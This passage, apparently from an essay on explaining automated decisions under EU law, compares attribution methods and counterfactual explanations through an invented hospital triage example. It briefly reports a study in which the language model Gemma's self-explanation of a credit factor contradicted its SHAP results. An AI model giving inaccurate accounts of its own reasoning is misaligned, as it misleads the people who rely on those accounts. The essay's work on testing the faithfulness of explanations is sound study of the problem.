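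The results are much worse for explanations written in sentences. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave two copies of a model different false facts. For example, one copy might treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other as a lawyer, so both would deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good measure of faithfulness should score the explanation that matches the copy under test higher than the other, and guessing would succeed half the time.

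None of the seven measures consistently beat guessing when tested on two models and four tasks. The most reliable, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. Two measures scored close to zero, probably because they give only a yes or no verdict and a tie counts as a failure. Some of the poor results may instead be due to flaws in the known answers, because in one task the copies seem not to have learned the false facts properly.

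Some tests of written explanations don't examine the model's decision. In one part of a measure described in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), a model writes questions based on an explanation and then checks whether the explanation contains the answers. The hospital's letter about blood pressure could easily pass this check, because a false explanation can still contain all the answers.

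A court-appointed expert could therefore check cited words more reliably than a free-form letter, and could refute an explanation more easily than confirm one. Running the triage model without "chest pain" would be enough to reject chest pain as the reason for the wait. To confirm that "history of anxiety" was the main reason, the expert would have to test other phrases and combinations in the full note, replace words as well as delete them, and compare the results with those for random selections of words.

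## Scores for the words in a text

Before a hospital can tell a patient which words lowered their score, someone has to find those words, usually with an attribution method. Such a method gives each word or phrase a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output. A positive number means the phrase raised the score for "urgent", and a negative number means the phrase lowered it. Only two phrases matter in the example note, so a reader can work through most of the common methods by hand.

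### Leave-one-out and gradients

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes a phrase, runs the model again and subtracts:

$$a_i = p(x) - p(x_{-i})$$

Here x is the whole note and x₋ᵢ is the note without phrase i. The whole note scores 0.35. Without "chest pain" it scores 0.05, so "chest pain" gets +0.30. Without "history of anxiety" it scores 0.80, so that phrase gets −0.45. Leave-one-out does the same calculation as an erasure test on a single phrase, so passing such a test is weak evidence for the method.

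A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Because a word can't be changed slightly, the software calculates a gradient for each number in the word's vector and combines the gradients into one score per token. The method requires the model's internal files, but a single pass back through the network scores the whole text.

To do this by hand, imagine that each phrase could fade in gradually. Let c stand for "chest pain" and h for "history of anxiety", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and suppose the score follows this formula, which reproduces all four invented scores:

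$$p(c,h) = 0.10 + 0.70c - 0.05h - 0.40ch$$

The gradient with both phrases fully present is 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30 for "chest pain" and −0.05 − 0.40 = −0.45 for "history of anxiety". These match the leave-one-out results only because the formula is simple. In a real network the two methods usually differ.

The last term, −0.40ch, is a joint effect that appears only when the note contains both phrases. The methods differ mainly in how they divide it.

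### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP applies them to models. It starts from a reference input, which here is a note with neither phrase. It then adds the phrases one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each phrase causes in the model's output.

If "chest pain" comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.80, and "history of anxiety" then lowers it to 0.35. In the other order, "history of anxiety" lowers the score from 0.10 to 0.05 and "chest pain" raises it to 0.35. "Chest pain" therefore gets the average of +0.70 and +0.30, which is +0.50. "History of anxiety" gets the average of −0.45 and −0.05, which is −0.25. For n phrases the formula is:

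$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[p(S\cup\{i\})-p(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all phrases, S is any group of them that leaves out phrase i, and p(S) is the score of a note containing only the phrases in S. The values always add up to the difference between the actual score and the reference score, which is 0.25 here. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation because even twenty phrases make more than a million different notes, so in practice the software tries only a sample.

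Integrated gradients also start from a reference input x′. The method moves in a straight line from there to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial p\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the fading example, the score for "chest pain" is the integral of 0.70 − 0.40α, which is +0.50, and the score for "history of anxiety" is the integral of −0.05 − 0.40α, which is −0.25. Both equal the Shapley values, though they would rarely match exactly in a real network.

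### LIME

LIME creates many versions of the note with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula g to the scores, chosen to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl[p(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2, \qquad g = w_0 + w_c c + w_h h$$

Each z is one version of the note, and its weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original. The fitted values of w_c and w_h are the attributions.

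If all four versions of the note count equally, LIME gives "chest pain" a score of +0.50 and "history of anxiety" a score of −0.25. If the full note has a weight of 1, the versions with one phrase missing have 0.5 each, and the version with neither has 0.05, the scores change to about +0.35 and −0.40. "History of anxiety" then has the larger score in absolute size. A patient reading the scores couldn't tell which weights the hospital had used.

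| Method | "chest pain" | "history of anxiety" | Larger effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | +0.30 | −0.45 | "history of anxiety" |
| Gradient, with fading phrases | +0.30 | −0.45 | "history of anxiety" |
| Shapley values | +0.50 | −0.25 | "chest pain" |
| Integrated gradients, with fading phrases | +0.50 | −0.25 | "chest pain" |
| LIME, equal weights | +0.50 | −0.25 | "chest pain" |
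| LIME, close versions favoured | +0.35 | −0.40 | "history of anxiety" |

### Which scores the hospital could send

These methods' results are all calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how this note's score would change if one phrase were removed. Shapley values take the difference in score between this note and one with neither phrase, and divide it between the two phrases. The patient wants to know why they had to wait, and leave-one-out comes much closer to measuring that.

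Suppose the hospital relied on the Shapley values and wrote that "chest pain" was the most important phrase in the note. The patient would probably conclude that the phrase had lowered their score, when it had raised it. Adding the plus and minus signs would fix that misunderstanding, but the patient could still misread the size of a value. A patient who read that "history of anxiety" counted for −0.25 would naturally add it back and get 0.60, whereas the real score without the phrase is 0.80. If the threshold were 0.70, they would wrongly conclude that the phrase had made no difference to the result.

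Leave-one-out is therefore legally safer for the hospital, especially if the hospital replaces the number with a sentence such as "without 'history of anxiety' your note would have scored 0.80, and you would have seen a doctor at once". Such a sentence is close to what the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and it gives the patient a specific claim to dispute.

Sending Shapley values isn't necessarily unlawful, since they follow from the model's real outputs. But the hospital would have to explain the reference note and the averaging, and it is hard to see how it could do so in a concise and intelligible letter. No court seems to have ruled on either kind of score for a language model.

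Shapley values do have an advantage when two phrases in a note contain the same information. Leave-one-out can give both phrases zero, a weakness the erasure tests also have, whereas Shapley values give them equal shares.

If a court demanded weights from the hospital, as the one in Wiesbaden did from SCHUFA, the hospital might answer with a table of Shapley values, but it would have to make clear that the table is valid for one patient only. For example, the value for "history of anxiety" changes from −0.25 to −0.05 when the note doesn't contain "chest pain".

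### Attention weights

Attention weights look like a shortcut, because the model calculates them anyway. In the classifiers that researchers argued about in 2019, a single attention layer combined the vectors of all the tokens into one:

$$h=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

Here hₜ is the vector for token t and αₜ is its weight. The weights are never negative, so a large weight on "anxiety" doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the score. Listing the tokens with the largest weights therefore isn't enough to explain the output.

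*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the idea on movie reviews, news, hospital discharge summaries and other texts. The main model was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in sequence. The paper compared the ranking of words by attention with the rankings from gradients and leave-one-out, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For discharge summaries, where the model had to detect diabetes or distinguish two types of anaemia, the average correlations were between 0.38 and 0.47. For one set of newsgroup posts, they were 0.14 or lower. The rankings agreed more closely in a much simpler network that averages word vectors, where correlations with gradients were 0.65 to 0.81 on the classification tasks.

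Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the output at 0.01. They concluded that highlighting words by attention can mislead people about the cause of an output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the correlation results but not this second experiment. The model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights inserted afterwards, separately for each text, don't belong to any trained model. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only one.

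They then replaced the learned weights with equal ones. This made almost no difference on two sets of news texts, which suggests that those texts were a poor test of attention. On diabetes, it lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.775 to 0.706. They also gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On diabetes, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend to different words. On anaemia, though, the weights from the model trained to attend to different words did as well as the learned ones (0.932 and 0.931), so this evidence is mixed.

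The dispute is now mostly of historical interest, because current language models have many attention layers instead of one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) also doubts that results from text classification apply to tasks such as translation, where attention matters much more. In *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024), Naim and Asher defend attention as an explanation for Transformers, but only after a calculation that isolates the part of the weights that affects the output. Some developers still use the scores more directly, and *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention scores for the sentences of a court case as a useful explanation. A hospital could show such scores to its own developers, but the scores would be a weak basis for a letter to a patient.

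### How often the methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that conflicts like the one between the triage scores are common in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For text, they trained an LSTM to sort news sentences by topic and compared each method's 11 highest-ranked words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words were in the same position on both lists. This measure is strict, since shifting a whole list down by one place would reduce agreement to zero. Correlations across all the words were higher, at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME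 and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between SHAP and the others. The study covered only one old text model, but the methods disagreed more on text than on tables with a few named fields.

In a separate survey, about two dozen researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. Hospital technicians are unlikely to have a better way of choosing.

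### What the numbers leave open

Krishna and colleagues showed that the methods conflict, but one of them might still be right. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on SHAP and integrated gradients that holds even when the attributions are calculated perfectly. A person who sees only the attributions can't be sure of doing better than guessing on some questions about how a model would respond to a changed input.

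The theorem requires the method to be complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference from the reference, as Shapley values do. With a linear method, if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. The model must come from a class flexible enough to behave one way near the input and differently elsewhere, as neural networks can. The reference data must include values outside the input's immediate neighbourhood, and the inputs must vary continuously or at least take more than a few values.

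The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean every SHAP score is useless. In experiments on real data, however, SHAP and integrated gradients also did little better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks per dataset and tested whether each method could tell, for example, if increasing an input would raise the output. Gradients and LIME did better on simple tables, but no method did well on images, and the experiments didn't include text.

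The theorem doesn't strictly cover the triage example, because a phrase that is either present or absent has only two values, but the same problem can still occur there. Suppose another patient's note contains "chest pain" and "known asthma" and scores 0.45, the same as a note with only "known asthma". As before, a note with only "chest pain" scores 0.80 and a note with neither phrase scores 0.10. "Known asthma" then adds 0.35 if it comes first and subtracts 0.35 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is exactly zero. A letter based on the Shapley values would therefore leave out "known asthma", even though the patient would have seen a doctor at once without that phrase in the note.

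Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to test it. For the asthma patient, one extra run would be enough.

### When the hospital chooses the method

Developers and doctors who want to improve a triage model share an interest in finding its mistakes, but a patient harmed by the wait and the hospital that may have to pay compensation do not. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the hospital in such a dispute has a reason to choose whichever explanation is hardest to attack.

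A hospital could do this without falsifying anything, because it can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and to some extent the model itself. Bordt and colleagues trained two different models on a diabetes dataset. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP gave clearly different explanations for the same patient. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of an accurate model were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained on random labels. All their examples used tabular data rather than text.

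The scores for the triage note depend on the reference. If the reference is a note with neither "chest pain" nor "history of anxiety", then "history of anxiety" gets a Shapley value of −0.25. If the reference is a typical chest pain patient, whose note contains only "chest pain", that phrase gets 0 and "history of anxiety" gets −0.45. A hospital worried about a complaint over its treatment of people with anxiety would have a reason to prefer the first reference, because it puts the score for "history of anxiety" closer to zero.

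Bordt and colleagues go further and claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. They seem right that no method divides up the joint effect in a uniquely correct way. But an expert can check that the note scores 0.80 without "history of anxiety". The hospital can still choose which such facts to report, so the patient needs protection against selective reporting as well as false statements. One partial remedy would be to fix the method, settings and reference before any complaint arises and use them for every patient.

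They also advise that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the hospital's explanations and test the model directly. A data protection authority could do that under its investigative powers. The patient usually can't run the model, so they have to start from what the hospital sends.

### Whether the decision was wrong

A patient who trusts the scores still has to show why the decision should change. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard explanation methods can't show this. Their theorems cover LIME, counterfactual explanations and Anchors (a method that finds short rules under which the output stays the same), but not SHAP.

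The argument starts with how people usually use an explanation, which is to compare it with what they already believe. A doctor might say that a history of anxiety should never make a patient with chest pain less urgent. LIME gives the phrase a negative score, which contradicts the doctor. Suppose the doctor is right, LIME's linear formula fits the model closely enough, and the inputs that LIME varies are independent of one another. The contradiction then proves that the model's estimate is wrong for at least one similar note. It doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong for this patient's note, or that a correct estimate would have crossed the threshold. Since nearly every model makes some mistakes, the hospital could accept the doctor's point and still stand by its decision.

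The proof is convincing for the kind of error Freiesleben and colleagues consider, where the estimate doesn't match the patient's real chance of being an urgent case. They leave aside ethical objections, such as discrimination. Knowing that the phrase lowered the score helps a great deal if a patient argues that the hospital shouldn't hold anxiety against anyone with chest pain. The patient doesn't have to prove that the estimate was wrong to make that argument.

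Leonelli (2026) objects in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model instead of the model. This is a good objection to LIME, whose linear formula can't represent the joint effect of the two phrases. It is less persuasive against leave-one-out, which subtracts one of the model's own outputs from another.

### A ranking for the AI Act

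Despite these problems, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks SHAP first among ten methods for explanations under Article 86 of the AI Act. The paper rates each method from 1 to 5 on qualities such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. A legal expert on the team decided which qualities each article requires, and a formula combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. The ten methods didn't include leave-one-out, gradients or attention weights.

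The three methods with the highest published scores for Article 86 are SHAP (0.80), Anchors (0.68) and RuleSHAP (0.67), which uses SHAP to select simple rules. The table shows where these scores come from. It also includes LIME and the counterfactual method DiCE, with scores for both calculated from the same published ratings.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Article 86 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
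| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Only SHAP's lead and LIME's low score look meaningful, since the three methods in between have almost the same score. Even those results depend on judgement, because ChatGPT drafted the ratings and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature. Varying the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't change the ranking, but this doesn't test the ratings. The researchers also note that the ratings are only relative and don't prove legal compliance.

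SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness is the hardest to accept. It assumes exact Shapley values, which are impractical to compute for most texts. It also includes full marks for identifying every influential input, even though exact Shapley values miss the phrase that decided the outcome in the asthma example. The ranking might help a developer choose which methods to try first, but a hospital shouldn't cite it as evidence that SHAP satisfies Article 86.

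### Language models and credit risk

Researchers also use SHAP to check language models' statements about themselves. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open language models with LightGBM, a conventional program made of many decision trees. The researchers gave the language models the details of loans from the American platform LendingClub and asked for the probability of repayment. They trained LightGBM on the same kind of data. LightGBM predicted repayment better, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the language models scored between 0.61 and 0.67.

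SHAP scores for 250 loans showed that all the models relied on similar information but ranked it differently. The language models relied most on the loan's grade, a letter from A to G, while LightGBM relied most on the sub-grade, such as B3. Part of this difference may mean little, because the sub-grade contains the grade and a model can use either. The models differed more clearly on the length of the loan, which was the third most important factor for LightGBM and hardly mattered for the language model Gemma.

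The researchers also asked each language model whether a given factor makes repayment more or less likely. The answers often matched the SHAP results, but not always. In Gemma's answer, a high ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely, but according to SHAP, high ratios raised the model's predicted probability of repayment. A bank that copied Gemma's answer into a refusal letter could have given a false reason.

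Despite the mismatch, Gemma's answer may still have been true, because the SHAP scores were approximated from a few random orderings and the question was about the factor in general, not a particular borrower. Still, the study shows that a lender shouldn't send a model's own explanation without checking it against the model's outputs. The loan data had 21 named fields, so the results may not apply to free text.

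### What a hospital can use attribution for

The safest legal use of attribution is to show which data the model used. If removing "history of anxiety" changes the model's output, the phrase affected that output, whatever its exact share. This helps the hospital meet the Court's requirement that people can understand which of their data went into the decision. But an attribution score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignored a phrase.

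It can also help the patient find a factual mistake. If "history of anxiety" came from another patient's file, a letter that cites the phrase gives the patient a reason to check it and ask for a correction. A letter that lists 40 entries from the file without indicating their effect is much less likely to help.

Within the hospital, attribution is useful for finding faults, a task in which the people involved share the same goal. Technicians could calculate attribution scores for thousands of past notes and find that the abbreviation "hx" often lowers the model's score. They could then remove it from some of those notes to confirm the effect. The same order works for individual letters. A fast method such as gradients would pick out candidate phrases, extra runs of the model would test them, and the hospital would report only the tested results.

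### Long texts and generative models

A triage note may be a few lines long, but the discharge summaries in Jain and Wallace's study averaged around 2,000 tokens. For a document of that length, leave-one-out would need about 2,000 extra model runs, and SHAP would need far more. AlMarri and colleagues used a version of SHAP that needs fewer runs. It took about 440 runs per loan for 21 fields, and by their formula it would take roughly 40,000 for 2,000 tokens with the same settings.

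Removing single words also becomes less informative, since a long file usually repeats its important facts. Scoring whole sentences or groups of related phrases reduces both problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when inputs are correlated, scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions, whereas scores for groups can work. But someone has to choose the groups, which gives the hospital one more way to influence the result.

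If a hospital uses a generative model's probability of "yes" as the score, all of these methods still work. Explaining a written assessment is harder, because each token has its own probability. One can combine them into a single number for the whole answer y to the input x:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The attributions then show which parts of the note made this exact wording more likely, not why the model rated the case less urgent. Each token also depends on the ones before it. Once the model has written "panic", the word "attack" is likely almost regardless of the note, so the scores for "attack" would mostly point to the model's own earlier text. If the answer contains a verdict, it makes more sense to score only the token or phrase that states it.

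The input also includes the hospital's instructions. An instruction to be cautious about sending patients straight to a doctor might affect the result more than anything in the note. An explanation that scores only the patient's words would leave this out, even though the instructions are part of the procedure the hospital actually applied.

The methods a hospital can use depend on its access to the model. Gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights require the model's internal files, which the hospital doesn't have if the model runs on the developer's servers. It can still remove phrases from the note and send it again. If the service returns only text, the hospital would have to send each version many times and count how often the answer is "urgent". An update to the model between the decision and the patient's request could also make the original result impossible to reproduce.

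## Explanations by changing the text, and what contesting a decision takes

The sentence "without 'history of anxiety' your note would have scored 0.80" is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output. It doesn't give any word a share of the score. For this note, a single deletion is enough. Usually someone has to search for a change that works and then choose among the many that do.

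### Finding the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, the method that most later work builds on, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently argued that the GDPR contains no right to explanation, and the new paper presented counterfactuals as explanations that controllers could give even without a legal duty to explain. In its loan example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan.

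To find such a statement, the software keeps the trained model fixed and varies the applicant's data:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here x is the real data, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the model's score for that version, and y′ is the score the applicant needed. The squared term grows as the score gets further from the target. The distance d grows with every change to the data, so it discourages unnecessary ones. The number λ sets how much the target matters compared with the distance, and the software keeps raising it until the score is close enough to the target.

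Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far people's values for detail k typically lie from the median. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. Raising the income by £15,000 then adds 1.5 to the distance, while removing one missed payment adds 1. If either change would secure the loan, the method selects the removal of the missed payment. This distance also tends to produce solutions that change only a few details, which are easier to read.

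An experiment on law students' grades shows how much the proposed changes depend on the choice of distance. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With an ordinary squared distance, the software proposed a race of 0.3, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, it proposed grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, which are impossible. With the distance above, the proposals made sense. For example, one black student would have had an average prediction if the student had both scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and been white. Wachter and colleagues treat this as evidence that the prediction depended on race, but they warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant.

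In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested something very similar, which was to tell people how far a variation in their data would have changed the result. The Court offered this as one possibility among others. It didn't ask for the nearest variation or settle who chooses the variation.

A counterfactual alone may also fail to meet the judgment's requirements. Wachter and colleagues write that counterfactuals "do not attempt to convey the logic involved", which is what Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR covers, although they also call counterfactuals a minimal form of disclosure about that logic. They accept that counterfactuals may be insufficient where someone needs to understand how a system works. The hospital should therefore also describe the procedure, including the threshold of 0.5. Because models change, it needs to compute the counterfactual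 when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model.

### Why text is harder

Software can raise an income one pound at a time and check how the score changes. No word is halfway between "anxiety" and "asthma", so a search through text has to try whole edits. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 50-token note has about 1.5 million possible single-token replacements and over a trillion possible two-token replacements.

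Most of these edits produce nonsense. A useful edit has to read like a real note and describe a patient who could exist. Wachter and colleagues compare counterfactuals with adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people barely notice but that make the model classify them differently. They conclude that whether the altered input comes from a "possible world" is at least as important as how close it is to the original.

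Even among readable edits, several may work equally well. The scores in this table are made up, like the earlier ones:

| Edit to the patient's note | Words changed | New score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete "history of anxiety" | 3 | 0.80 |
| Replace "anxiety" with "angina" | 1 | 0.93 |
| Add "sweating" | 1 | 0.58 |
| Misspell "anxiety" as "anxeity" | 1 | 0.61 |

Any of these edits would have sent the patient straight to a doctor. The deletion is the largest by word count, but it gives the patient the clearest reason. Replacing "anxiety" with "angina" removes a mental health condition and adds a heart condition, so nobody can tell which of the two changed the decision. The misspelling points to a weakness that the hospital's technicians should know about, but it is of little use to a patient.

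### How software writes the edits

MiCE, published by Alexis Ross and colleagues in 2021, trains an editing model to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. It then uses gradients to find the words that mattered most to the prediction, blanks out some of them, and has the editor fill the gaps to fit a different label. It searches for the smallest share of the text that it can blank out to change the prediction. Polyjuice, published by Tongshuang Wu and colleagues the same year, is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on pairs of similar sentences. It writes variations of a requested kind, such as a negation or a changed quantity, without using the model being explained. The user then has to run the variations through that model to see which ones change the result.

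Newer methods have a general-purpose language model edit the text. FIZLE prompts it for a minimal edit. The CGG (2025) prompt also lists the quarter of the words with the highest attribution scores. Causal What-Ifs (2025) has the language model criticise and revise its own attempts. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) adds feedback about the model under examination. If an edit fails to change the result, the language model receives the examined model's confidence, attribution scores or a written critique and tries again, stopping as soon as the result changes.

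The table shows results for edits by Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), with a BERT classifier as the model to explain. Each cell gives the share of edits that changed the classifier's output, followed by the similarity in meaning between the original and edited texts, where 1 is the maximum.

| Method | Movie reviews | News topics | Sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIZLE | 92.4%, 0.87 | 41.6%, 0.71 | 40.2%, 0.90 |
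| CGG | 88.7%, 0.87 | 52.6%, 0.69 | 30.7%, 0.85 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2%, 0.79 | 63.6%, 0.46 | 37.2%, 0.82 |
| iFlip, written critique | 99.6%, 0.90 | 90.0%, 0.53 | 56.6%, 0.82 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 100%, 0.90 | 97.5%, 0.46 | 59.2%, 0.86 |

Changing the classification of movie reviews is nearly a solved problem, since swapping a few words of praise or blame is often enough. In news articles, *iFlip* almost always changes the topic, but the result has a similarity of 0.46 to the original, which makes it closer to a new article than to an edit. For the sentence pairs, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, about two in five attempts still fail. None of the datasets contains clinical notes. Similarity in meaning is also only a rough guide to the size of an edit, since adding "no" before "chest pain" is a tiny edit that reverses the medical meaning.

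A generative model can also edit a text to change its own answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested this on ten open models with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters. The share of edits that changed the answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The researchers also tried a prompt that told the model to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence, which made the explanations more plausible. The explanations weren't more faithful, though, because the edits didn't consistently change the answer more often, and overall did so less often.

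Failed edits do little harm, because the hospital can detect them by running the model once more and then discard them. Choosing among the successful ones is harder, and the usual measures don't help much. Hong and Roth (2026) point out in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that success rates and text similarity don't measure whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do.

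### Three purposes of an explanation

Deleting "history of anxiety" raises the triage score from 0.35 to 0.80, so the patient learns a reason for the wait. But they can't change their medical history. They could only act on the information next time by not mentioning the anxiety, which no hospital should encourage.

This doesn't make the explanation useless. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate three purposes that people often run together:

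| Purpose | Question | What would help in the triage case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justifying the system | Should the hospital use this model at all? | Error rates for all patients and for particular groups |
| Recourse | How can the person get a better result next time? | Very little |
| Contesting | Should the hospital revoke or change this decision? | The effect of "history of anxiety" on this score |

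Most technical work has focused on recourse, which suits a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Recourse assumes that the decision was acceptable and that both sides want to cooperate. But a person who contests a decision suspects a mistake, and the organisation may not want it found.

The two purposes also call for different counterfactuals. Advice for next time has to concern things people can change, but the strongest grounds for contesting a decision often concern things they can't, such as race, sex or age. Recourse software often leaves these out of its search, and such a search would never show the patient the phrase they most need in order to contest the decision.

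Huang and Grote define contestability as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They count a review, a correction or a new run of the procedure as revoking it. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not prove that the decision was wrong. This standard partly answers Freiesleben and colleagues, who showed that an explanation can't prove an error in the patient's own case. For example, an explanation showing that a phrase about anxiety outweighed chest pain seems a good enough reason for someone to review the decision.

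What the patient needs also depends on what happens after they object. Wachter and colleagues note that Article 22(3) could lead to several procedures:

- A nurse assesses the patient afresh and ignores the model.
- A nurse decides after considering the score, the objection or both.
- Staff check the data and the processing, and the model then decides again.
- The software issues a new decision without any human involvement.

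Someone with chest pain most urgently needs a fresh assessment by a nurse, and an explanation hardly affects that assessment. The explanation matters much more if the model will decide again, because the same note would produce the same 0.35. After the visit, nobody can undo the wait, but the explanation can still support a complaint, a claim for compensation or a correction to the file. If a nurse makes the new decision, it is no longer solely automated, so the patient loses the Article 22 safeguards against it.

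### Which errors counterfactuals reveal

Counterfactuals help most in cases of discrimination. If a job applicant learns that they would have got an interview had they been white, they may need no further evidence to demand a review. But applicants often need more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. The relevant counterfactual is that he would have got interviews with better test results, but someone still had to show that his disorder had affected the results and had little bearing on the work.

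The triage patient is in a similar position. Doctors may consider a history of anxiety, so assessing its effect on the score requires medical knowledge.

A controller can also miss discrimination by testing too few changes. An applicant might still be rejected if only their race or only their sex were changed, but get an interview if both were. With ten such characteristics, and only one alternative for each, there are 1,023 combinations to test. Huang and Grote point out that supplying them all would be expensive. They also doubt that anyone can sensibly define the smallest change, so they think people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves an improper factor, even if a smaller change would also have worked.

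Counterfactuals are less helpful when a pattern is sound in general but wrong for one person. In another of their examples, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he ate meat. Vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He, or someone helping him, can use the counterfactual to spot the mistake only if they know all this. Similarly, if a triage patient's anxiety started after a heart attack, the phrase that usually suggests panic would be a reason for concern about their heart.

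Errors in the data are easy to miss. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She will discover the error only if the counterfactual she receives mentions the ratio. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

This applies even more to text because staff leave things out. If a patient said that the pain was spreading to their left arm and nobody typed it, deleting words from the note cannot reveal the omission, but the patient would notice it at once on reading the note. A hospital should therefore send the note along with any counterfactual. The general right of access to personal data already entitles the patient to ask for the note.

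### Letting people test their own changes

Since no single counterfactual suits everyone, Huang and Grote propose letting people submit a limited number of their own. The patient could add the missing left-arm symptom, delete "history of anxiety", or change the recorded sex, and see the new score each time. This lets the patient use facts that only they know. It also makes it harder for the hospital to send only the counterfactuals that serve its interests, a practice that Huang and Grote, following earlier work, call "explanation hacking".

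Changing a fact in the text can also be informative when the outcome stays the same. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) calls this a semi-factual explanation. If the score stays at 0.35 when the note gives a different sex, the patient has less reason to suspect sex discrimination, though a combination of factors could still be responsible.

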